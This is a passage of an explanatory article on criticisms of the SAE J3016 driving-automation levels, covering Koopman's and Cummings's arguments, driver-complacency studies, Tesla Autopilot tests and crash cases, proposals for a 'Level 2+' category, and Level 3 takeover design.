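# Criticisms of the SAE J3016 driving-automation levels from safety engineers and human-factors researchers

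## What do the SAE levels measure, and are they a safety scale?

SAE International, an association of engineers in the automotive, aerospace and commercial-vehicle industries, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), in a technical document called SAE J3016. Journalists use the levels to explain new cars, legislators use them to decide which vehicles a law covers, and carmakers use them to describe their plans. Safety engineers and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, argue that people misread the levels as a measure of safety or progress, that the definitions leave out what keeps a supervising driver attentive, and that Level 3 relies on people to do something they do badly.

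### The six levels

SAE issued the first edition of J3016 in January 2014. It took most of the scheme from a 2013 study by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute on the legal consequences of vehicle automation, and added a sixth level for full automation. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is a joint text with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes it under its own number. No newer edition had appeared by December 2026, though one is in preparation. ISO's catalogue lists its version as "to be revised", and DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of work on a successor to August 2023.

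J3016 assigns levels to individual features rather than to whole vehicles. One car can have a Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and a Level 4 valet-parking feature, and its level at any moment is that of the feature the user has switched on. To classify a feature, J3016 divides up the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to events. The task excludes deciding where and when to go. A feature's level depends mostly on the answers to three questions.

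At Level 0, the driver steers and controls speed. A Level 1 feature takes over one of these tasks, as adaptive cruise control does with speed, and a Level 2 feature takes over both at once. The feature has to do this continuously. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so a car with only that feature is still at Level 0.

J3016 uses the term "object and event detection and response" for noticing what happens on the road and reacting to it. A Level 2 feature does some of this, because it has to find the lane lines and the car ahead, but it will miss things, so the driver must supervise it and do the rest. From Level 3 up, the system does all of it, and J3016 reserves the name "automated driving system" for systems at these levels.

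Levels 3 and 4 differ in who handles the fallback, which is what must be done when the system fails or leaves its operational design domain. That domain is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which its maker designed it to work. At Level 3, a person handles the fallback. This "fallback-ready user" need not supervise, but must take over when the system issues an alert called a request to intervene, or when the vehicle evidently fails, for instance when a tyre blows out. At Level 4, the system itself must be able to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state such as standing on the shoulder. Level 5 is the same without the limits on conditions, so the system can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could.

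| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
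| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The table allocates jobs. It has no column for how well anybody does them.

### Assigned, not measured

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, has argued that the levels are not a safety scale. In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), he argues that a Level 2 or 3 car might be safe, but one that meets only the minimum requirements for its level probably isn't. He takes most of the premises for this argument from J3016 itself.

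Under section 8.2 of J3016, the manufacturer assigns the level, which expresses its design intention. The committee adds that no complete set of tests could identify or verify the level. It openly accepts some odd-looking results. A Level 5 feature that meets a road it cannot handle does not automatically drop to Level 4. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep at the wheel is still the fallback-ready user. A prototype that its maker intends as Level 4 is Level 4 even while a test driver sits ready to take the wheel. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, adds the reverse case of a car that crosses the United States without a single intervention but is still Level 2 because its maker intends a human to supervise.

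It makes sense for the maker to assign a feature's level. A user needs to know whether to watch the road, and one good trip is poor evidence about that. The maker knows how the feature works and what its testing found, so it is better placed than an outside tester to assign the roles. But a level isn't a safety rating, because a feature that performs poorly keeps the same level. Two cars with identical hardware and software could also have different levels because their makers assigned different roles to the people inside them.

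### Labels or ranks

In Section 8.3 of J3016, the committee calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are labels, like those on bus routes, and don't put the levels in order. The committee denies any hierarchy of merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment. Level 4, for example, is not "better" than Level 3 or Level 2. The committee also rules out fractions such as 2.5. The industry term "Level 2+", for supervised systems that do more than keep lane and speed, is not part of J3016 either.

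The levels are not strictly "nominal", because they are ordered by how much of the driving the machine takes on, and each criterion in the scheme builds on the one before. The committee's own language implies this order. In section 8.14 it lists "a step-wise progression through the levels" among its improvements on the German scheme, and it says that a struggling Level 5 feature is not "demoted". It is hardly surprising that people read the numbers 0 to 5 as a ranking.

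The SAE levels are ordered by how they divide driving between the driver and the system, and the committee can fairly deny, in section 8.3, that this order also ranks them by merit. Koopman (2024) agrees, writing in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* that the levels were never meant as a deployment path "despite the use of a numbering system". In a 2022 essay, Koopman called it a common mistake to present plans as a progression from Level 2 to 3 to 4, but expected carmakers to keep doing so.

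The scope of J3016 is another reason, perhaps the simplest, not to treat the levels as a safety scale. J3016 excludes electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking because they step in only for a moment and leave the driver's role unchanged. Yet by the definition SAE International adopts, the main purpose of these systems is safety, not comfort or convenience. A carmaker could fit the best emergency braking on the market and the level would stay at 0, but adding a mediocre lane-centring and cruise-control package would give the car a Level 2 feature.

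### The least a Level 2 feature must do

A feature does not have to perform well to be assigned an SAE level. Under Section 8.1, J3016 "imposes no requirements" and implies no judgment of how a system performs, so conforming to it means only fitting the definition. The committee also warns against misusing the levels to criticize a feature. If a feature sometimes relies on a remote person for the fallback, one may conclude that it is not Level 4, but not that it is therefore "non-compliant" or "unsafe".

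The Level 2 definition requires only that the feature steer and control speed together for a sustained period and that the driver do the rest. Koopman says it leaves out two things.

The SAE levels don't require driver monitoring, usually a camera that checks whether the driver is attentive, so a feature without it can still be Level 2. The SAE committee describes monitoring as a countermeasure against misuse, including over-reliance "due to complacency", and calls it primarily useful at Levels 2 and 3. Koopman regards its absence from the definition as a serious gap because people are bad at supervising reliable machines, and get worse as the machines become more reliable.

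Level 2 also doesn't require a feature to stay inside its design domain. Under a note to section 5.4, all Level 3 and 4 features monitor the limits of their domain and prevent operation outside them. The note exempts Levels 1 and 2, where the driver decides whether it is appropriate to switch the feature on. A maker can therefore design a Level 2 feature for divided highways and allow it to engage on a street with cross-traffic without changing its level. Koopman objects that drivers often cannot judge when the feature is appropriate to use, even if they try. Lane paint fades gradually, and a driver cannot know when the camera stops detecting it.

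Together, these gaps mean that a car could steer and hold its speed, engage on any road, never check whether the driver is awake, give no warning before it makes a mistake, and still conform to Level 2. The text of J3016 is therefore enough to show that conforming to it does not establish safety. Koopman's stronger claim, that such a car is *unlikely* to be safe, requires evidence about how real drivers behave when they supervise.

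Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, has a partial answer. She said in SAE International's interview *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) that every Level 2 system then on the road had some form of driver monitoring, and that a separate SAE committee was writing guidance on the subject. But "some form" covers a wide range. Wendling described how easily owners defeated Tesla's version, which sensed hands on the steering wheel, by hanging a counterweight on the rim. A car with that sensor and a car with a good eye-tracking camera are both Level 2, so a buyer can't tell them apart by level.

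### An airport shuttle and a car in the rain

How hard a feature's task is depends heavily on where the feature operates, and the level number leaves that out. In Section 6 of J3016, the committee treats the division of roles and the operational design domain as two independent axes, but explains that the taxonomy collapses them "into a single set of levels" for simplicity.

The SAE committee's own example shows that a feature with a lower level can be harder to engineer. Driverless people movers and airport shuttles have run for decades on enclosed courses, where the route is fixed, physical barriers keep everyone else out, and the vehicles are sheltered from the weather. No one aboard has any part in the driving, so the shuttle is Level 4. The committee compares it with a Level 3 feature that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and sometimes in bad weather. The Level 3 feature has to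 recognise and respond to far more, so it has to meet what SAE International calls "a significantly higher technological bar".

The committee draws this conclusion only about difficulty, but the comparison also applies to risk. The shuttle behind barriers has very little to hit. The car in the rain shares its road with lorries, cyclists and people who step out without looking, and it depends on a human to take over when its system fails. A higher level doesn't necessarily mean lower risk, though, because a Level 4 robotaxi on the same wet streets would meet the same hazards as the Level 3 car.

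The order of the levels has some meaning if the design domain stays the same. On a given stretch of motorway, a Level 4 feature has to do everything a Level 3 feature does and also guarantee its own fallback. The maker therefore promises more at Level 4, but the level doesn't measure how well the feature performs what was promised. Even the promise can vary a great deal within a level. Koopman imagines two systems that are both legitimately Level 4: one pulls over every kilometre and waits for the driver to get it back up to speed, and the other is a robotaxi that never fails inside its permitted area.

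J3016's remedy for this is to describe a feature by both its level and its design domain, a pair the committee calls a usage specification. An example is "Level 3, in dense traffic on access-controlled freeways". Much of the shuttle problem would disappear if everyone did this, but the full phrase is too long for a headline.

### The chair's defence

Wendling's general reply to the critics was that J3016 is a convention. The committee could have drawn the lines elsewhere, but the scheme is "comprehensive and internally coherent". Wendling told SAE International that people could not have these arguments without it.

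This defence is stronger than it may sound, because Koopman's own recommendations depend on the scheme. For a safe Level 2 car, he recommends J3016 Level 2 plus effective driver monitoring, which would be hard to specify without an agreed definition of Level 2. The strict boundaries also help. "There are no in-betweens!" Wendling said of "Level 2+". A maker cannot class a car as driving itself if the person in the driver's seat still has to watch the road, and that clear division is useful to anyone in that seat.

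Koopman accepts the SAE definitions and puts much effort into correcting people who misquote them, but he objects to what people use them for. In *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, Koopman (2021) blames much of the public confusion on the levels being defined from an engineering point of view rather than the driver's. He has proposed his own categories, based on the driver's responsibilities.

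The interview with Wendling offers some support for this diagnosis. Wendling acknowledged that to follow how the definitions fit together, "you sort of have to be a geek". The interviewers, two editors of SAE's own magazines, were well informed for laymen, but they suggested that driver assistance and automated driving systems were the same thing. They later mistook the driver of a car with Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free highway system, for a fallback-ready user, and Wendling had to explain that Super Cruise is Level 2 and that its driver must pay attention at all times.

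Wendling also conceded that the committee had found no correct way to draw object and event detection and response in its public chart. This is unfortunate because Level 3 differs from Level 2 in whether the machine does all of that work, and so in whether the driver may look away. Koopman, a critic of the levels, takes a similar view to Wendling, the committee's chair, on this narrow point. *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (Koopman, 2021) argues that anything meant to inform consumers must be "readily apparent from a single picture", and that J3016 fails that test.

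### "It was never about safety"

Defenders of J3016 can reply that the document does not claim to be a safety standard, so it makes little sense to fault it for being a bad one. Koopman agrees that it makes no such claim. Sections 8.1 to 8.3 make this clear, and anyone who treats Level 4 as a higher safety grade than Level 2 is ignoring the text.

J3016's opening page weakens this reply. The committee lists answering "questions of scope when it comes to developing laws, policies, regulations, and standards" as one purpose of the levels, and its guiding principles include making the document useful in "engineering, law, media, and public discourse". Wendling, by contrast, called J3016 an engineering standard that is "not really aimed at the general public", and pointed laypeople to the simplified chart. But that chart also refers to safety. In the version that SAE Update (2022) printed, drivers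 at Levels 0 to 2 must steer, brake or accelerate "as needed to maintain safety". Because the committee invites lawmakers and the press to use the levels, it shares responsibility for how they use them.

In September 2016 the US Department of Transportation adopted J3016's definitions in its policy on automated vehicles. The policy made manufacturers responsible for determining the level of their own systems, as Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reported. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the department's road-safety agency, would review the choice and advise a manufacturer if it disagreed.

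Deciding which vehicles a law covers is different from deciding which vehicles are safe. A legislature can use J3016's definition of Level 4 to specify which vehicles it is regulating, then write its own performance requirements. A law needs some definition, but this one depends on the maker's intention. According to Koopman, many US state laws on autonomous vehicles apply at Levels 3 to 5 but not at Level 2, so a company that wants to avoid them has a reason to put a person in the car, call that person the supervisor, and declare the system Level 2. Koopman calls this the "Level 2 loophole".

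Section 8.2 of J3016 says it is incorrect to classify a feature as Level 2 merely because a test driver supervises it, if the design intention is Level 4. But the same section acknowledges that no test can reveal a feature's level, so a sceptical regulator would have to prove what the company intends. Wendling expected lawsuits and criticism from rivals to deter firms from selling a Level 2 feature as Level 3. That seems right for firms that claim too high a level, but it does little to stop a firm from claiming too low a level, because the low claim keeps the human responsible for a crash.

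The reply that the levels were "never about safety" accurately describes J3016, but it is a much weaker defence of basing safety law on the standard. Koopman concluded in 2022 that no government should write the levels into its safety regulations. Regulators can write rules without them. For example, the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which allows drivers to take their eyes off the road in slow traffic, does not mention the SAE levels.

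## Can drivers safely supervise Level 2 and "Level 2+" cars?

The safety of a Level 2 car depends on how well its driver supervises it. Even trained operators struggle to stay attentive when watching a machine that rarely fails. Human-factors researchers call this decline in attention "automation complacency."

### Why attention fades

Koopman uses stop signs to explain how a more reliable feature can make drivers less attentive. If the feature stops at only half of them, the driver soon learns not to trust it and stays ready to brake, but after 999 successful stops in a row, hardly anyone will be ready at the thousandth. Each uneventful stop gives the driver less reason to check, so attention drifts. When the feature fails, the driver notices late, needs time to work out what is happening, and may be out of practice at responding. An alert person can react in a fraction of a second, but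 Koopman estimates that someone who has tuned out may need tens of seconds to grasp the situation, by which time a fatal crash could already have happened.

Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, draws her examples from aviation. *Hands Off*, her 2016 testimony to a US Senate committee, came with a 2014 paper in which she and Jason Ryan describe Northwest Flight 188, whose two pilots overshot Minneapolis by about an hour in 2009. With the autopilot on, the pilots started talking, opened their laptops and missed at least one message from air traffic control. They realised where they were only when a flight attendant asked about the landing time. They landed safely, but a driver rarely has that long to recover from a lapse in attention.

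Cummings also warns of "mode confusion", in which a person is mistaken about what state the automation is in. Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, gave an example in August 2026. He had used Full Self-Driving, Tesla's most capable supervised system, for years. According to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, he wrongly assumed it was on, bent down to pick up his phone, and crashed into oncoming traffic.

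Making a system more reliable can make the car safer or more dangerous. The risk is greatest when the system is good enough that the driver stops paying attention but still needs the driver to catch its errors. In an example with invented numbers, a feature misses one stop sign in ten, and an alert driver fails to catch one in a thousand of those errors, so the car runs one sign in 10,000. If the feature improves to missing one sign in 1,000, but the driver relaxes enough to miss half of its errors, the car runs one sign in 2,000, which is five times worse. If the feature misses only one sign in 100,000, the car does better than it did at the start even with the driver asleep.

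Koopman draws a similar curve but labels it conceptual. The data needed to plot a real one are hard to get. US carmakers must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but Koopman noted in 2022 that the reports omit miles driven, so outsiders cannot calculate a reliable crash rate. Most of the direct evidence concerns where drivers look and how fast they respond.

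### A month with Autopilot

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as a personal car for a month while cameras recorded the driver and the road. The cars had Autopilot, which combines lane centring and adaptive cruise control. Autopilot inferred attention from the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it sensed no force, it showed a flashing message and then beeped. If the driver still did nothing, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

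Mueller and colleagues counted 3,858 of these reminders in 1,233 trips, or about three a trip. As the weeks passed, drivers responded faster, so fewer reminders escalated. But they also set off more first-stage reminders and spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the alerts escalated. The Car Guide's *Distracted Drivers Learn to Skirt Limits Set by Partial Automation Systems* reported that drivers responded too slowly to prevent escalation in 72 cases, 16 of which ended in a lockout.

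Mueller and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that drivers adapt to whatever the car enforces, because a stricter system could teach them better habits. But this car required a nudge of the steering wheel, so drivers learned to nudge it.

The sample was small, with only 14 drivers, 12 of them men. All of them had the reminders, so the experiment cannot show how they would have behaved without them. Complacency also does not always build up slowly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which ran the research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a companion study of another system. IIHS reports in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that some drivers in that study multitasked more as they grew comfortable, while others were more distracted from the start.

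### Three Teslas on a test track

Supervising is easier if the driver can predict when the machine will need help. Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, tested how predictable it was. They took three 2018 Model 3s from a car-sharing service and put each through four scenarios, with about ten runs per car in each. One scenario was a stretch of interstate in North Carolina, where the driver touched the wheel only in response to alerts or to avoid danger. The other three were on a closed track:

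- a mock construction site, where a painted line shifted the lane and traffic cones blocked the old one;
- a drift towards the edge of the road with only cruise control on, where the car's emergency steering should have stepped in;
- two sharp bends with no lane markings, where the driver ignored every request to take over.

Bauchwitz and Cummings counted behaviour as unsafe if it would probably have led to an accident with a distracted driver.

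| Scenario | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway (share of alert cycles) | 2% | 35% | 5% |
| Construction site (share of runs) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Lane departure (share of runs) | 30% | 60% | 63% |
| Unmarked bends (share of runs) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cars did best on what looks like the hardest course, the unmarked bends, where Autopilot kept control and brought the car to a safe stop in all 30 runs. In half of the runs on the much simpler lane-departure test, the cars gave no alert and made no steering correction.

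The same car could also behave differently from one run to the next. Car 2 entered the bends ten times at the same speed. In five runs, it first alerted the driver an average of about 120 feet into the bend. In the other five, it drove about 1,250 feet before alerting the driver, so one run could not show a driver what to expect in the next.

Three cars are a very small sample, and they ran different software versions. Car 2 also had a newer computer and all-wheel drive. These differences may explain some of its erratic behaviour. Tesla has changed its software many times since March 2020, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a Tesla sold today would behave. The results still show that a safety test of one car on one day can miss a lot.

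These are criticisms of particular cars, and Cummings's published work contains much less about the SAE levels themselves. In the track study, she and Bauchwitz use "Level II" just as a description. In their 2014 paper, she and Ryan discuss an older scale from NHTSA and argue that cars at its Levels 2 and 3 are better described as "driver optional" than driverless. They say that while a human shares authority, the designers must make sure that this person understands the system's limits, knows what it is doing and can tell when to step in.

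*Informing Autonomous System Design* (Cummings, 2018) sorts tasks by whether they take skill, rules or knowledge, and relates these categories to uncertainty. Staying in a lane mostly takes skill, stopping at a red light means following a rule, and handling an unfamiliar situation takes knowledge and judgment. Cummings told the McKinsey Global Institute in 2021 that she draws the line at whether a car can "reason under uncertainty". SAE J3016 instead separates Level 2 from Level 3 by who is responsible for watching the road.

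### Who takes the blame

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to get it, ran a stop sign and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The resulting case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, went to a federal jury in Miami in July 2025. Cummings was an expert witness for the plaintiffs.

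Cummings called Autopilot "defective" and told the jurors that its monitoring was not enough to keep drivers attentive, according to Local 10's *Expert calls Tesla Autopilot 'defective' in Miami federal trial* (2025). Cummings also testified that drivers had trouble accessing the warnings in the owner's manual and that Tesla already had a problem with people ignoring the car's alerts, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025). Unlike Tesla, other carmakers were using geofencing, which stops drivers from turning on a feature where it isn't meant to be used.

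Tesla blamed the driver, McGee. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that he had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 miles per hour in a 45 zone and had repeatedly set off the inattention warnings. The plaintiffs did not deny that he was distracted. According to the law firm WSHB, they argued that Tesla was also responsible because it let Autopilot run on a road outside its design domain and monitored drivers mainly through steering force. The jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee.

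Koopman describes the driver's position in such cases as a "moral crumple zone", a term from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person in this position absorbs the blame for a system they had limited control over, which protects the system and its maker. Cummings saw something similar in the Navy, where a fellow pilot died when his jet's software reset and left the rudder out of position. The report attributed the accident to pilot error, although the only clue to the problem, she told the McKinsey Global Institute, was several menus deep.

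Chinese courts have convicted drivers over fatal crashes that happened while an assistance feature was on. Economic Daily's *智能辅助驾驶不是自动驾驶* ("Smart driver assistance is not automated driving", 2026) describes two recent cases in which a driver killed a man standing near a broken-down or overturned vehicle. One driver was looking at his phone, and a court sentenced him to 21 months in prison. In the other case, the court stated that the Level 2 system could not recognise or avoid stationary obstacles, and gave the driver a suspended sentence of 11 months.

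It is fair to hold these drivers responsible, since their job was to watch the road. Koopman mainly argues that blame is poor prevention, because it does little to deter other drivers from slacking off and can't give anyone superhuman vigilance. He offers no data on deterrence, but the second Chinese case supports the wider point, since punishing the user doesn't fix a system that cannot detect a man in the road.

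### Does driver monitoring work?

The obvious remedy is a better monitor than a force sensor. In March 2024, the IIHS published its first ratings of such safeguards. None of the 14 systems it tested met all of the driver-monitoring requirements, though Ford's came close (Fortune, 2024). Regulators outside the United States have since gone further. UN Regulation No. 171 requires newly approved systems to monitor the driver's gaze, with head position as a fallback.

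Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, tested this kind of monitoring in a driving simulator at the Technical University of Munich. Forty-five people each made five 25-minute hands-free city drives. The system warned them if they looked away for five seconds straight, as the UN rule requires, or for a total of ten seconds within half a minute.

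For 22 of the drivers, the automation worked perfectly until late in the fifth drive. Then the car headed for a construction barricade without slowing down or giving a warning. The first sign of trouble was that it ignored a speed limit 50 metres before the barricade, just under six seconds away at 30 km/h. Three drivers had already stepped in by then. Of the other 19, eight came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two drivers in all hit the barricade.

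No one in the experiment faced the barricade while driving manually, so it's unclear how many of these close calls the automation caused. The participants were also mostly young men, and they were in a simulator, where a crash doesn't hurt. Still, the monitoring met current standards and seemed to have an effect. Drivers' eyes were off the road about 20% of the time in every drive, with no significant rise, but some drivers responded dangerously late. A camera can show that a driver is facing the road, but Mueller and colleagues point out that no system on the market can detect what the driver is thinking.

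The other 23 drivers had a system with announced limits, which warned them and handed back control five times in each drive, for example at a difficult left turn. These drivers trusted the system less, and Nkusi and colleagues conclude that the limits improved their interventions. This fits Koopman's account of complacency, since people who regularly have to take over have a reason to stay ready. But it is awkward for carmakers, because fewer interruptions are a major selling point.

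Another option is to keep the automation on when the driver adjusts the steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation. Owners whose systems stay on during manual steering were 40% to 48% less likely than owners whose systems switch off to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The survey covers only what people said they would do, and different brands may attract different drivers.

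Koopman wants monitoring to develop into "attention management", in which the car helps the driver stay engaged. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car should drive more cautiously and eventually stop somewhere safe. That seems like the right direction, but the Munich results suggest that a gaze camera alone won't be enough on city streets.

### Defining "Level 2+"

The industry is heading toward city streets. Nvidia, Mobileye, Qualcomm, Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz all use terms such as "L2+" and "L2++", according to SAE's podcast episode *Regulation, Risk, and the Rise of L2++* (2026). J3016 forbids such labels, and J3016 contributor Steve Shladover treats "Level 2+" as more marketing than reality in Urban Innovate's *#8 The SAE Levels of Automation Explained w/ Steve Shladover*.

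Koopman would rather define the term "Level 2+" than ban it. In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, he proposes classifying a Level 2 feature as Level 2+ if it can also move from one road to another at an intersection or interchange. He also proposes that lawmakers regulate Level 2+ together with Level 3.

Under the proposal, a system that keeps the car in its lane and maintains its distance from the car ahead would stay at Level 2, even if it also changes lanes on the same road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving would be Level 2+ because it makes turns at intersections, and Navigate on Autopilot, an older Tesla feature, would be Level 2+ because it takes motorway ramps. In a state whose automated-vehicle law starts at Level 3, adopting the proposal would bring both features under that law.

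Koopman groups them with Level 3 because he doubts that any normal person can watch closely for hours while a car drives almost perfectly. He thinks the car will have to keep itself safe until the driver re-engages, which could take 10 or 30 seconds or longer. Turns make supervision harder. If a car waiting to turn left suddenly pulls out in front of oncoming traffic, the driver has to notice and brake after it has started moving, whereas a person driving manually would have waited.

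The main advantage of this definition is that anyone can check it. A regulator can see whether a car turns left, but would have to take the manufacturer's word for what it designed the car to do.

However, the boundary doesn't closely match the problem. Drivers also lose concentration on long, straight motorways, where the stricter rules wouldn't apply to a plain Level 2 feature. McGee was using Autopilot to follow a single road in Key Largo, so Koopman's definition would have left it at Level 2. Geofencing would have been more relevant in that case. Koopman does want Level 2 features to enforce their design domains and monitor drivers with cameras, but as a separate measure.

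Koopman acknowledges that Level 2+ is also not strictly a subset of Level 3. A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task and requests help when necessary, while Full Self-Driving relies on the driver to catch its errors. If legislators required a Level 2+ car to keep itself safe for 30 seconds after a failure, they would in effect be requiring something close to a Level 3 system. Some makers might then have to withdraw their features, which Koopman might consider a success.

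### Prototypes with a person at the wheel

The definition would also narrow the Level 2 loophole. A prototype robotaxi that turns at intersections would come under the stricter rules even if its maker called the car Level 2 and the test driver a supervisor. Section 8.2 of J3016 already rules out calling such a prototype Level 2, but an onlooker can't tell a Level 4 prototype from a Level 2 car, because both have a person watching the automation and ready to intervene.

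The person supervising a Level 2 car need not be inside it. Koopman imagines a robotaxi without a steering wheel whose maker calls it Level 2 because someone supervises it remotely, perhaps along with nine other cars. He would regulate any such vehicle as a robotaxi, whatever level its maker claims.

The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, told a US House subcommittee in January that the proposed SELF DRIVE Act would "federalize the Level 2 Loophole". The group said the Act would require NHTSA to adopt the SAE levels but would apply only to Level 3 and above.

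### Is a clear duty enough?

Defenders of the strict boundary reasonably worry that the "plus" in "Level 2+" may suggest that drivers can watch a little less, even though Level 2 requires them to watch. An official Level 2+ could make this worse by giving the industry's label some authority.

But drivers can know that they must supervise the car and still fail to do it well. The 14 Autopilot users had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. The Munich researchers reminded their drivers before every trip that they were responsible for monitoring the system. Even so, some drivers in both groups looked away or reacted too late.

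Legislators could keep the driver's duty clear without adding a "Level 2+" category. A law can set requirements for "Level 2 features that turn at intersections" while the driver remains responsible under J3016 for watching the road. Koopman would probably accept this, since he cares more about the regulations than about the wording of J3016.

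## Can a Level 3 driver take over in time?

At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road, which is dangerous at Level 2, but must be able to start driving again when needed. Whether this is safe depends largely on how much warning people get and what the car does if they don't respond.

### What the user has to do

Under section 5.4 of J3016, the fallback-ready user is responsible for answering requests to intervene and noticing evident vehicle failures. Some of those failures, such as a broken suspension component, may not trigger a request. In section 8.5, SAE International calls these failures "kinesthetically apparent", meaning the user can feel them.

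The user then has to decide what to do. They can drive on if the car still works, but otherwise they have to bring it to a minimal risk condition.

Under note 4 to section 5.4, the request to take over will come "within sufficient time" for the user to respond appropriately, but the committee doesn't say how many seconds that is. This is somewhat circular, since critics question whether any practical warning is long enough for someone who has been watching a film.

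A Level 3 system "disengages an appropriate time" after asking the user to take over. If the user still hasn't responded by then, J3016 doesn't require the car to do anything. Section 8.6 describes an optional "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on, but this is outside the taxonomy. Some Level 3 features can also pull over on their own when there is a clear shoulder, which the committee permits but doesn't expect.

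The user can also take over without a request. A Level 3 system must then disengage immediately, because the user may have felt a failure that the system isn't monitoring. A Level 4 system may delay disengaging, for example in a tight bend, until the user's steering shows that they are fully re-engaged. Level 3 therefore offers less protection when a user grabs the wheel before understanding the situation, even though it relies more on the user.

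### If nobody responds

In 2018, Toshiyuki Inagaki of the University of Tsukuba and Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology criticised the 2016 edition of J3016, asking whether a system should disengage after a set time when it can't be sure that anyone has taken over. In symposium slides from that March, Inagaki used Air France Flight 447 as a warning. In 2009, its autopilot disconnected at high altitude because the airspeed readings disagreed. The pilots were professionals with far more training than most drivers, but they responded badly and the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic.

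Inagaki and Sheridan compared four kinds of request:

| What the request asks | What happens if the driver does nothing |
|---|---|
| Take over within a set time (J3016's basic model) | The system disengages when the time runs out, and nobody is driving |
| Take over, with the system staying on until the driver has done so | The system keeps control and heads for a minimal risk condition |
| Take over within a set time, or refuse | The system disengages when the time runs out, but keeps control if the driver refuses |
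| Take over at once | The system disengages almost immediately, and nobody is driving |

They ranked these by expected benefit. Suppose the driver takes over with probability *p*. Let *a* be the benefit of a successful takeover, *b* the benefit of the system handling the fallback itself, and *c* the harm from nobody driving. The basic request has an expected benefit of *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*. If the system instead stays on until the driver takes over, the expected benefit is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which is higher by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*). They ranked staying on first, followed by the option to refuse, J3016's basic request, and the immediate handover.

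This result follows almost directly from the assumptions. One is that the system can handle the fallback, which may be false if the failure has disabled its sensors or computer. Another is that drivers are as likely to respond to a request that keeps the system on as to the basic request, but a driver who knows that the system will handle the fallback may not bother to respond.

The second assumption probably matters less, because a car with nobody driving is so dangerous. With invented values of 10 for *a*, 6 for *b* and 1,000 for *c*, the basic request is worth slightly less than zero even if 99% of drivers respond. Staying on is worth 8 even if only half respond.

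Inagaki and Sheridan also considered having the car slow down as it issues the request to take over. This gives the driver more time, but it isn't always an improvement. If the system stays on after the request and handles emergencies better than the driver, the extra time encourages more drivers to take over from it.

In the 2016 edition, the driver was responsible for the fallback at Level 3, so a system that stays on until the driver takes over didn't fit that level. Inagaki and Sheridan argued that it didn't fit Level 4 either, because a Level 4 user doesn't have to respond to anything. This design matched Level 4 in the 2014 edition, called "High Automation", in which the system asked the driver to take over and carried on if the driver didn't. Inagaki and Sheridan proposed either widening Level 3 to include the design or adding a new level for it between 3 and 4.

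The 2021 edition makes a new level seem less necessary. One of its Level 4 examples is a motorway feature that alerts the person in the driver's seat before the exit and performs the fallback itself if that person is asleep. The committee doesn't count this alert as a request to intervene, since safety doesn't depend on the person responding. But the main objection still applies to Level 3, because the 2021 definition allows a system to disengage even if nobody has taken over driving.

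### Koopman's three routes

Koopman is particularly worried about failures that come without a warning. In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles*, he explains that while a Level 3 system is working properly, the user doesn't have to spot objects it misses, contrary to common belief. But the user may have to react instantly to some vehicle failures after being told that the car drives itself.

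He doubts that ordinary drivers will notice failures that seem obvious to an engineer. He has seen people drive on with a flat tyre or smoke pouring from the engine. Even someone who feels a wheel come off in fast rush-hour traffic would probably hit another car before realising what had happened.

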